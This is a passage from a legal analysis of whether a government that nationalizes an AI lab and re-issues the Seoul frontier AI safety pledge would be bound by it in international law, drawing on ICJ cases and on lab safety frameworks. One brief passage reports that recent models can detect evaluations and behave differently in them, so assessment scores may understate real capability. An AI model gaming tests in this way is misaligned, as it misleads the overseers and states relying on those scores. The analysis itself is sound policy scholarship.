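The signatories also wrote that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes may evolve. Read literally, the numbered commitments are themselves the approaches, so only the outcomes are fixed. Outcome 1, that the developer will "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", is much too general to enforce. A government could therefore drop commitment IV and say that it was now managing risks in another way. Another state would reply that an approach is a method, which a promise not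 to deploy a dangerous model is not. That is the more natural use of the word, but the phrase in parentheses supports the government's reading, and a court has to resolve real doubts in the government's favor.

The duty to explain such changes in public is much clearer. Courts can enforce a duty to explain even when they leave the decision itself to the state. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the ICJ accepted that a treaty gave France very wide discretion to refuse a request for judicial assistance, subject to good faith. It held that France had broken a separate duty to give Djibouti its reasons, though it did not fault the refusal itself.

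Commitment VII does not require the developer to publish anything that "would increase risk", and a government could say this of almost any technical detail that a rival might copy. The commitment also exempts commercial secrets, but that exception would matter less to a state.

The definition of frontier AI limits every clause to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A specialized model for designing pathogens would fall outside it, however dangerous. A general-purpose model that was at the frontier when the lab trained it might also fall outside the definition if competitors had overtaken it by the time the government deployed it.

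### The promise not to develop or deploy

The last sentence of commitment IV is the best candidate for a binding obligation. In it, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They use the verb "commit", whereas elsewhere in the same paragraph they describe processes they "intend to follow". They also promise to refrain from something, as France did. Because the promise covers development, it would apply to a model that a state trained in secret and never released.

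The developer sets the thresholds in commitment IV and judges whether a model has reached them, whereas France did not decide for itself what counted as an atmospheric test. A state that wanted to deploy a dangerous model could set the threshold just high enough that the model did not reach it.

A company can change its safety thresholds without acting in bad faith. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026, list of policy updates). Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It revised the new definition in April and again in July, when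 it acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change does not look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, because Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not crossed the old threshold. But a foreign government would still have found it hard to say what the company had promised from one month to the next.

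The words "cannot be applied" leave another gap. If safeguards exist but would take a year to install, then on a literal reading the state could deploy the model now without breaking the promise, because mitigations can be applied. The previous sentence in commitment IV may not close this gap, because the developer promises there to set out a process under which developers develop and deploy models "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". To argue that the developer must also follow the process, another state would have to rely on commitment VI, under which the developer adheres to commitments I to V.

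OpenAI's experience with its model Astra in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply even a firm instruction to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The company is then to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

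On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, partly because of a separate security incident, it had stopped one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest controls, while many other tasks remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

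A foreign government that read "halt further development" might have expected all work on Astra to stop. OpenAI could answer that in August it had only a suspicion and had already specified stricter controls. The company did accept real delays and costs. If a state had made the same promise and acted the same way, a court reading the promise restrictively would probably find no breach.

A claimant's best evidence would be the state's own records. If the lab's safety staff had reported that a model's risks exceeded the threshold and could not be reduced, and a minister had ordered its release anyway, the state would have acted against its own assessment. But the government might dispute whose assessment counts. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject. After a takeover, the minister might hold that power and could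 sign a statement that the risks were acceptable. A court could then ask only whether the minister had acted in good faith, and a rival state would rarely have the internal documents to prove bad faith.

### When the developer is its own home government

The clauses on taking advice from home governments and sharing sensitive details with them mean little if the state is the developer, because it would be advising and informing itself. The same is true of commitment I, under which the developer considers the results of tests by its home government, among others.

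Another state could argue that the clauses were meant to get a second opinion, so a government that owns the lab must now consult someone else. This is a sensible reading of what the companies wanted in 2024, but it would add a duty that is not in the text, which restrictive interpretation is meant to prevent. The signatories also mentioned "trusted actors", a wider group that could include foreign governments or their AI institutes, but the state would still choose whom to trust.

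The clause on aligning thresholds with the home government's international agreements would also add little, because the state already has to comply with its treaties.

After a takeover, the government could hardly claim ignorance of a risk its own staff had documented, whereas a private company can hide test results from its government. To restore the outside check, the government would have to rewrite these clauses and name the foreign institutes that would see the results.

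### Whether the lab's safety framework comes with the pledge

The Seoul text leaves the thresholds to the developer, so a court applying commitment IV would probably look for them in the lab's own safety framework. But the opening would have the government promise only to publish a framework, not to follow the one it acquired with the company. Under commitment VI, the government would adhere to commitments I to V. The phrase "adherence to that framework" appears only in commitment VIII, under which the developer explains how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess that adherence.

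On a restrictive reading, then, re-issuing the pledge does not turn the lab's framework into the state's promise. The best counterargument relies on the phrase "pre-defined thresholds" in commitment IV. If a state left the lab's framework in force and had no other thresholds, it would seem to have meant the thresholds in that framework. The phrase also suggests that a state cannot raise a threshold after a model has reached it. But the signatories did not say how far in advance a developer must define a threshold or how long the developer must keep it.

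If the pledge includes the framework, a court would also have to decide which version applies. In 1957 Egypt cited the Suez company's works programs by number. A government taking over an AI lab would be wise to cite the framework's version number, because AI companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's policy was in its first version when the company signed at Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic had issued eight more versions by July 2026.

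The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophes unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that the company dropped that language. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

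Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version onward it let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund were critical of the rewrite at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguards.

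A change to the company's framework could decide whether a state is still bound. If a government had nationalized Anthropic in January 2026 and re-issued the pledge with the framework as it then stood, other states could have argued that it had to stop when it could not make a model safe. If the government had instead promised to follow the framework "as amended", the changes made a month later would have largely removed that duty, without the government telling other states anything new.

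OpenAI loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk, and that it would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. The clause OpenAI adopted has more conditions than Fortune described. The company may adjust its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Two months earlier, in a report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) had described the coming update as part of refining its approach to risk.

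A clause that depends on what competitors do is awkward in a promise between states. If the American government adopted it, a reckless release by a Chinese company could lower the safeguards that the United States owed to every other country, and the countries with the most to lose might have no connection to either lab.

By late 2026 it was also unclear which of OpenAI's documents a government would inherit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, says that the company uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The company planned to revise the Preparedness Framework after the Astra episode. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, contains early guidelines on the evidence the company thinks developers should need before continuing frontier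 training, and another framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's methods from training to release. A promise to follow "the lab's safety framework" would leave a court to choose among these documents.

The pledge allows a signatory to make such changes if it explains them. Both companies published lists of what they had changed, but their explanations were not always complete. Williams and Freund found no explanation in Anthropic's rewritten policy for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. If a state re-issued the pledge and then did the same, other governments would have a small but fairly clear complaint, since the state would have promised to give its reasons.

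### How well companies have kept voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on compliance. It examines eight commitments that leading AI companies first made to the American government in July 2023, on topics including outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The signatories at Seoul repeated all eight topics as "current best practices" in the second paragraph of their text, so the findings are directly relevant to part of the pledge.

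The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on information the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company may have acted and still scored zero. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence, and companies have an obvious reason to keep security measures secret. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of what companies did.

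The researchers had to write their own criteria because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. A court would have less freedom to do this, and if it had to invent the test for a state's compliance, it would probably conclude that the promise was not specific. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, which is close to what Principle 7 requires of states. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers voluntary commitments by AI labs the weakest institutional design among six ways of governing AI, though this is one analyst's judgment.

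Precise wording makes even small failures visible. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of model tests three days late. It could identify the delay because its policy had set a three-month testing interval, which it then extended to six months to avoid rushed testing. A pledge simply to develop AI responsibly would have set no deadline against which to measure a delay.

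### Three government texts compared

Imagine three governments, each of which has nationalized a lab and issued one of these declarations:

- **General promise:** "The government is committed to developing and deploying advanced AI responsibly and to managing its most serious risks."
- **Verbatim re-issue:** the Seoul text, with "the government" in place of "organisations".
- **Dated promise:** "From 1 January 2028, the government will not deploy, for any user inside or outside the state, an AI model that completes more than 5 of the 100 hacking tasks in the annex. Before each deployment, assessors chosen by two other governments will run the tasks at the laboratory and publish the score."

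A court could not hold the state to anything under the general promise. France had promised to refrain from an act that other states could identify when it happened. But two governments could watch the same AI deployment and disagree about whether it was responsible, and the pledge's text would not help a judge decide between them.

If a court accepted that the government meant to be bound by commitments it called voluntary, the verbatim re-issue would give it a few duties to apply. The state would have to publish a framework with thresholds, assess a model before deploying it and explain its changes of approach. It could not release a model if its own assessment placed the model above the thresholds and it had no way to reduce the risk. To tell whether the state had broken this last duty, another state would need to know what the lab had concluded about the model, and the government could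 keep that secret under the exception in commitment VII. France's neighbors, by contrast, could tell that a nuclear test had taken place without access to French files.

The dated promise is much closer to France's. A court would ask whether the state had deployed a model after the start date, whether the assessors had run the tasks, and what the score was. It could answer these questions without estimating the risk of a catastrophe or asking what the government considered tolerable. The state could be in breach even if the model never harmed anyone.

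Letting assessors into a lab has some precedent. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover a secure workspace on site, disputes and the publication of results. A government might be less willing to admit foreigners to a lab that also works for its intelligence agencies. If the government chose the assessors itself, other states would have less reason to believe the score.

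The dated promise is also narrow. It would allow the state to deploy a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking, or to train a dangerous model and keep it ready for use. France's promise covered only atmospheric tests, and a court would interpret this government's promise just as strictly.

The score may understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It is also studying whether models perform differently in tests than in real use. Rost writes that recent models can detect a test and change their behavior, and that full access to the model and its training records does not solve the problem. If a model completed four tasks during the assessment and forty after deployment, the state would have kept its promise as written. The government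 could let the assessors replace the tasks every year to make the test harder to game, but it would then be promising to respect a limit it had not yet seen.

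## Withdrawing from the promise, and who could enforce it

Suppose a state has nationalized an AI lab, and the state's president has declared to the world that it "undertakes" not to deploy any model above a fixed threshold. The wording is clear and the promise binds the state. Three years later, a new government wants to deploy such a model. It can try to withdraw the promise first, or deploy the model anyway and see whether other states can do anything about it.

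### When a withdrawal is arbitrary

Under Principle 10, a state cannot revoke a binding declaration "arbitrarily". To decide whether a withdrawal is arbitrary, the International Law Commission would consider any terms on revocation in the declaration, how far the states that benefit from the promise have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. The list is open-ended, so a court could also ask whether the government had consulted anyone before it withdrew.

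The ILC based the principle on the Nuclear Tests judgments, in which the ICJ found that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. The ILC inferred from this that a state keeps some power to end its promise. The inference is reasonable, but the Court was interpreting French officials' statements and did not explain when France could reconsider.

The commentary is also worded so loosely that a hasty reader could think it lists other states' reliance as a ground for withdrawing a promise. The ILC must have meant that reliance counts against withdrawal, since a promise is hardest to take back when others have acted on it in good faith.

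### Notice, and the American declaration of 1946

The ICJ dealt with a related question in 1984, early in Nicaragua's case against the United States. In 1946 the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with other states that had done the same. The acceptance was to last five years and then continue until six months after the United States gave notice to end it. On 6 April 1984 the secretary of state told the United Nations that the acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect and for two years. Nicaragua sued three days later.

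The International Court of Justice (1984) held that the notification could not stop the case. It accepted that a power to modify or end a commitment is "inherent in any unilateral act of a State", but said that a state is not free to amend its solemn commitments as it pleases just because it made them unilaterally. The United States had added the six-month clause "freely and by its own choice", so it had to comply with it.

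The United States replied that Nicaragua's own acceptance had no time limit, so Nicaragua could have ended it immediately, and that the United States should have the same freedom toward Nicaragua. The Court answered that a state cannot use reciprocity to escape the terms of its own declaration. It also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn immediately, because good faith requires reasonable notice before a state ends a commitment of indefinite length, and three days was not enough.

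Declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction are unusual because each state that makes one gains the right to sue the others. The International Law Commission left them out of the Guiding Principles but considered the Court's reasoning about them "fully applicable" to ordinary declarations. That may be too broad, because a state that leaves the jurisdiction system gives up its own right to sue, while a government that withdraws an AI promise may give up nothing. But the Court's reasoning on notice depends only on what the state wrote, so it also applies to an AI promise.

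If a government had promised a year's notice before deploying a model above its threshold, it would have to give that notice even if its rivals had promised nothing. The Seoul text has no notice period, so a court would probably require a reasonable one. For a model that is good at hacking, a reasonable period might be the time other states need to repair the software it could attack. President Eisenhower set a precedent in December 1959, when he said the United States was free to resume nuclear tests after a voluntary pause but would announce any resumption in advance.

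### How strict the change-of-circumstances rule is

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. The ILC wanted the same "strict limits" to apply when a state withdraws a unilateral declaration.

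Iceland tried this argument in the early 1970s. In 1961 Britain and West Germany had accepted its 12-mile fishing zone, and Iceland had agreed that disputes about any further extension could go to the International Court of Justice. When Iceland announced a 50-mile zone, both countries sued. Iceland's prime minister had told parliament that legal opinion on fishing zones had changed. Iceland seemed to be arguing that, since states now generally recognized a 12-mile limit, it was no longer bound by the agreement to go to court that it had given in exchange for British recognition. The court answered that Iceland had already received the benefits of the bargain and had to keep its own side.

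In the German *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case (1973), the International Court of Justice required a change of circumstances so great that performing the duty would be essentially different from what the state had originally undertaken. However, the duty was only to let the Court hear the dispute, and new fishing methods could hardly make that more burdensome.

Hungary had better reasons to leave a treaty. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. It stopped work in 1989 because it feared environmental damage, and on 19 May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later. By then communism had collapsed in both countries, the project looked less profitable, and environmental science and law had developed further.

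The International Court of Justice (1997) held that none of this justified ending the treaty. The political system of 1977 was not closely enough connected with the treaty's purpose, and lower profits did not radically transform the duties. New environmental knowledge had not been "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had articles that allowed the two states to take it into account. The Court concluded that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases". It also called Hungary's termination premature, mainly because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty when Hungary announced it was ending it.

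The changes still affected what the two countries had to do. According to the International Court of Justice's press release on *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court found both states in breach and told them to carry out the treaty while taking account of the situation that had developed since 1989. A court might similarly hold a government to an AI promise but let it replace an outdated test with a better one.

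The rule on changed circumstances should arguably be more lenient for unilateral declarations than for treaties, because a treaty partner has usually given something in return for stability, while the audience of a declaration often has not. In Principle 10, the ILC made changed circumstances one factor to weigh, not a condition that a government has to meet, but it limited that flexibility by referring to Article 62 in the commentary. A court could go either way, but Article 62 is the only well-developed law on the subject, so a government would be unwise to count on a milder rule.

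### The excuses a government might offer

A government would probably argue first that a rival had caught up. It could not easily call this unforeseen, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both written clauses about competitors into their safety frameworks before 2026. The rival's progress also would not transform the duty, because holding back a model would still be the same act, even if it put the state at a greater disadvantage than before.

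The excuse would be much stronger if the government had said at the outset that its promise depended on what others did. In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union extended its pause several times before resuming tests in February 1987. Whether or not the announcement was legally binding, this was hardly an arbitrary withdrawal, because Gorbachev had stated the condition in advance.

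New evidence might show that models above the threshold are less dangerous than people believed. The Danube judgment suggests this would be a weak reason to withdraw, because anyone who sets a risk threshold for AI expects the science to change. The Seoul signatories said so when they wrote that their approaches "may evolve". A government that copied this clause could use it to revise a threshold and explain why. But the clause would also make it harder to argue that new evidence had ended the whole promise, just as the Danube treaty's flexible articles counted against Hungary.

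The government might instead treat the "may evolve" clause as a right to withdraw. Under Principle 10, a court would look first at such terms, but the signatories reserved only a right to change their approaches, and they promised to explain the changes. If a government removed its ban on deployment as soon as its own model crossed the threshold, with a one-paragraph explanation, it would be claiming the kind of arbitrary power that the ICJ refused to read into the French statements. If the clause did give the government that much freedom, a court would more likely conclude that there had never been a binding promise.

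National security is not one of the factors in Principle 10. If the declaration contains no exception for it, the government might plead necessity, which excuses a breach without ending the obligation. Under Article 25 of the ILC's rules on state responsibility, breaking the promise must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril" (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states that benefit from the promise, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the state helped to cause the emergency.

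A government that wanted to deploy a dangerous model would struggle to meet nearly all of these conditions. The model would pose a severe risk by the government's own threshold, often to other countries as well. A state that had been racing its rival would have contributed to the emergency it was invoking. In the Danube case, the Court found that the dangers Hungary feared in 1989 were neither sufficiently established nor imminent. Even if the plea succeeded, the promise would bind the government again once the emergency ended, and it might still have to compensate others for their losses.

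An election would not help either, if even the end of communism did not release Hungary from a treaty about dams.

### Estoppel and the Chagos award

Other states might still have a claim in estoppel even if a court found that the government had never meant to be bound. Estoppel depends on whether another state relied on a statement to its detriment, not on what the speaker intended. The best example concerns promises that Britain made to politicians in one of its colonies.

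On 8 November 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean from Mauritius, then a colony. Britain gave undertakings at Lancaster House in London to secure the consent of Mauritian political leaders (Talmon 2016, *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*). It promised, among other things, to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defense and to do what it could to preserve Mauritian fishing rights. Mauritius became independent in 1968, and British governments repeated the undertakings over the following decades. In April 2010 Britain created a marine protected area around the islands, and Mauritius began arbitration under the law of the sea convention.

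In its award of 18 March 2015, the tribunal held that Britain could not deny that the undertakings bound it. Mauritius was not yet a state in 1965, so Britain could not have owed it an international obligation then. But Britain repeated the promises after Mauritian independence in 1968, and Mauritius relied on them by not pressing its claim to the islands as hard as it might have. The tribunal considered this rule, estoppel, most useful when it is unclear whether a promise was originally meant to be legally binding, because a plainly binding promise needs no proof of reliance.

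The practical result was modest. The tribunal unanimously found that Britain had broken the convention by creating the protected area, according to the American Society of International Law. The breach was largely a failure to consult Mauritius properly about its rights. By three votes to two, the tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether Britain was the "coastal State" entitled to create such an area, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release.

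The Chagos award is encouraging for other states in the takeover scenario. It suggests that a statement with no force in international law when first made, such as a company's pledge, could come to bind a state that keeps repeating it to other governments. However, Britain had made the original promises itself, to identifiable people who gave their consent in return. A government that takes over a lab starts with a pledge that the company made to no one in particular. To be bound, it would have to repeat the pledge as its own, probably to a government that had a reason to care about it.

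### Why estoppel failed for Bolivia

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2018), Bolivia cited the Chagos award to argue that estoppel exists to create obligations where a state did not intend to be bound. Chile answered that estoppel matters only when a state's intention is uncertain, and that it had obviously not intended to be bound. The International Court of Justice did not settle that disagreement. It found that Chile's statements of willingness to negotiate did not imply any obligation, and that Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage.

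Bolivia also argued that a century of Chilean statements had given it a legitimate expectation of talks, which would not have required proof of reliance. The Court noted that arbitrators use this idea in disputes between foreign investors and governments, under treaties that promise investors fair treatment, but it refused to infer from this a general rule between states. A government that merely expected a nationalized lab to keep its pledge would therefore have no claim on that basis.

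Bolivia also failed to establish an obligation based on Chile's silence. When Bolivia signed the law of the sea convention in 1984, it referred to negotiations over its access to the sea, and Chile did not object. The Court held that a state's silence matters only if the other state's conduct calls for a response, and Bolivia's statement had not alleged that Chile was under any obligation. A foreign ministry that wanted to rely on a government's silence about an AI pledge would need to write that it considers the pledge legally binding, not merely that it welcomes it.

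### What reliance on an AI pledge could look like

A rival state might cancel a training run because the declaring state had promised to hold back its most dangerous models. A smaller country might let the nationalized lab's models run its hospitals or power grid, or postpone spending on defenses against AI-assisted hacking. The rival or smaller country would have to show that it acted because of the promise. A shortage of chips or money would explain a canceled training run just as well. The best evidence would be a cabinet decision that was made at the time and cites the promise, followed by a note telling the declaring state what the government had done.

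A state that slowed a secret program would also have to reveal the program to prove that it had slowed it. It might do better to argue that its restraint had helped the state that made the pledge. The Court's definition of estoppel also covers reliance "to the advantage of the party making" the representation, and a government keeps its lead longer when its rival slows down.

If the original promise was binding, a rival could also use this evidence of its restraint to argue that the first state must at least give it time to catch up before withdrawing. Even a successful estoppel would probably protect only the states that had relied on the promise, while a binding promise to the whole world would also benefit states that had not relied on it.

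### Who may complain and what they may demand

Under Principle 1, "States concerned" may require a government to honor its declaration, but the ILC did not define the term. Its articles on state responsibility are more helpful. Under Article 42, when a state breaches an obligation it owes to everyone, any other state that the breach specially affects counts as injured. A country whose power grid the model had attacked would easily qualify.

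Article 42 also covers breaches that radically change every other state's position "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". The ILC had disarmament treaties in mind, where each party disarms because the others do. The wording fits a unilateral AI promise badly because such a promise gives no other state a duty to perform, even though one state's breach could restart a race.

States that are not injured can complain under Article 48 if the obligation is "owed to the international community as a whole". The International Law Commission described the French statements of 1974 and Egypt's Suez declaration as *erga omnes* undertakings because they were addressed to the world. Lawyers also use the phrase for duties that states owe to all others because of the importance of those duties, such as the ban on genocide. It is uncertain whether a promise falls under Article 48 merely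 because a president addressed it to the world.

The ICJ has let states sue over breaches of treaties they belong to, even when the breach did not injure them. In 2012 it ruled that Belgium could demand that Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, because every party to the Convention against Torture has an interest in the others' compliance. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia's case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention to proceed. Neither decision involved a unilateral declaration, so it is unclear whether an uninjured state could enforce one. A government could remove that doubt by writing that any state may invoke its promise, though few governments would want to.

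An injured state may demand that the other state end the breach, give guarantees against repetition, and repair the harm. Repair normally means restoring the earlier situation, then compensating for losses that can be measured in money, and finally giving "satisfaction", which may be an apology. Uninjured states may demand an end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, and reparation on behalf of those the breach harmed.

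These remedies suit some AI breaches better than others. A government can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. If it has published the model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, nobody can restore the earlier situation, and Article 35 does not require restitution that is materially impossible. A country that was frightened but not harmed by the model might get no more than an acknowledgment that the other state broke its promise.

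States can also lose a claim by waiting. Under Article 45, a state cannot invoke another's responsibility if its own conduct shows it has accepted that the claim has lapsed. Governments that watched a nationalized lab exceed its thresholds for years without objecting would find it hard to complain later.

### Which AI states a court could reach

A state with a right to complain may still have no court that can hear its case. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the ICJ held that it needs the consent of both states even when the duty is owed to everyone. States may accept the court's jurisdiction in advance for most disputes, but the countries most important to AI have mostly not done so.

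| State | General acceptance | Limits that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended in 1986 | — |
| China | None by the present government | — |
| France | Ended in 1974 | — |
| South Korea, United Arab Emirates | None | — |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes disputes with past or present Commonwealth members and most disputes about nuclear weapons; requires six months' warning |
| Canada | Yes | Excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members |
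| India | Yes | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth members and measures for national security and defense |
| Germany | Yes | Excludes disputes about deploying its armed forces abroad or using its territory for military purposes |
| Japan | Yes | None obviously relevant to AI |

The International Court of Justice could therefore not hear a claim against the United States or China over a nationalized lab unless that government agreed or a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction. Reciprocity limits claims further, because a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction broadly can rely on the reservations of a state that sues it, a rule the Court restated in 1984. If India sued Japan over an AI promise, for example, Japan could try to use India's national security exception to block the claim.

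In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed claims against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. In 2016 the judges dismissed them because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to those governments beforehand. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A few months later Britain added its nuclear exclusion and the six-month warning requirement. It also keeps the right to change its acceptance with immediate effect, so it could add an exclusion for AI before anyone sued.

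A government can agree in its declaration that the Court may hear disputes about the promise, as Egypt did for part of its Suez declaration. The Nuclear Tests judgments provided a way to return to the Court, but New Zealand could not use it in 1995. A promise that no court has examined would have no such provision.

A state that wins its case may still be unable to enforce the judgment. After losing on jurisdiction in 1984, the United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, this time with six months' notice. The Court ruled against it in 1986. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

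### Countermeasures

Under the ILC's articles, an injured state that cannot take its case to a court may still take countermeasures. It could, for example, suspend landing rights under an aviation treaty until the other state withdraws the model. It must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

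Countermeasures may not include the use of force, so the articles would give no legal basis for bombing a data center. Hacking a lab to disable a model is a harder case, because some governments, including Britain, accept that a cyber operation can be a lawful countermeasure if it does not amount to force. But an operation that destroyed the only copy of a model would be irreversible.

A rival that had made a similar AI promise to the whole world would have difficulty justifying its suspension as a countermeasure, though suspending it would seem the natural response. Countermeasures may affect only what a state owes to the offender. If the rival deployed its own dangerous model, it would also break its promise to every country that had done nothing wrong.

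The law is unsettled for uninjured states. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. Many governments have frozen Russian central bank assets since 2022, and lawyers still disagree about whether these freezes are countermeasures.

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. If a tribunal later finds that the AI promise was never binding, the suspension of landing rights was itself a breach. Doubt about a promise's legal status therefore favors the government that made it. Cautious states would probably limit themselves to unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending research cooperation.

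### Proving a breach inside a secret program

Other states would have to prove a breach that the government could keep secret. The ICJ faced a similar problem in its first case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and Britain had no direct proof of who had laid them. In 1949 the Court ruled that a state that cannot get evidence from another's territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences from it leave no room for reasonable doubt. It concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

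A large AI program also leaves circumstantial evidence. Foreign intelligence agencies can observe data center construction, chip purchases and heavy electricity use. From this they might infer that a state had trained a very large model, but not that the model had exceeded a threshold for hacking or biology. An attack would reveal more, if investigators could show that a particular model had carried it out and that the state had deployed that model.

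The Court has few ways to make a state disclose documents. In the Corfu Channel case, it asked Britain for certain naval orders. Britain refused because they were secret, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. A government with an AI lab in its defense ministry would refuse for the same reason.

The proof might come from people inside the program instead. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments suspected this but learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. A lab's employees could similarly expose a broken AI promise, though perhaps years too late.

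### Legal status without a court

Many international lawyers would reply that a legal promise has its effect mainly outside court. Most disputes between states never reach a judge, but governments still argue about them in legal terms. A state that has only announced a policy can answer a complaint by saying the policy has changed, whereas one that has made a binding promise must deny the breach, dispute the promise's meaning or offer an excuse. Other governments can test each of these answers. The state's own lawyers can also object before the deployment, when an objection is most useful.

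Some evidence supports this view. Egypt kept its promises on canal tolls although the ICJ could not have enforced them. France never returned to atmospheric testing after 1974, although it had withdrawn from the Court's jurisdiction. But Egypt needed the revenue from shipping, and France could test underground instead. The Soviet biological weapons program is evidence against the view, since the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty for well over a decade while its officials denied doing so.

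A promise's legal status probably matters most when others can see a breach and the government cares what they think of it. That status would add something to a promise about publicly released models, but much less to one about a secret military system. In his declaration in the Bolivian case, as summarized by the International Court of Justice, President Yusuf wrote that relations between states cannot be reduced to "their bare legal aspects" and that some disputes need other means of settlement. For a secret AI program, those means would have to include some way for outsiders to see what the lab was doing.
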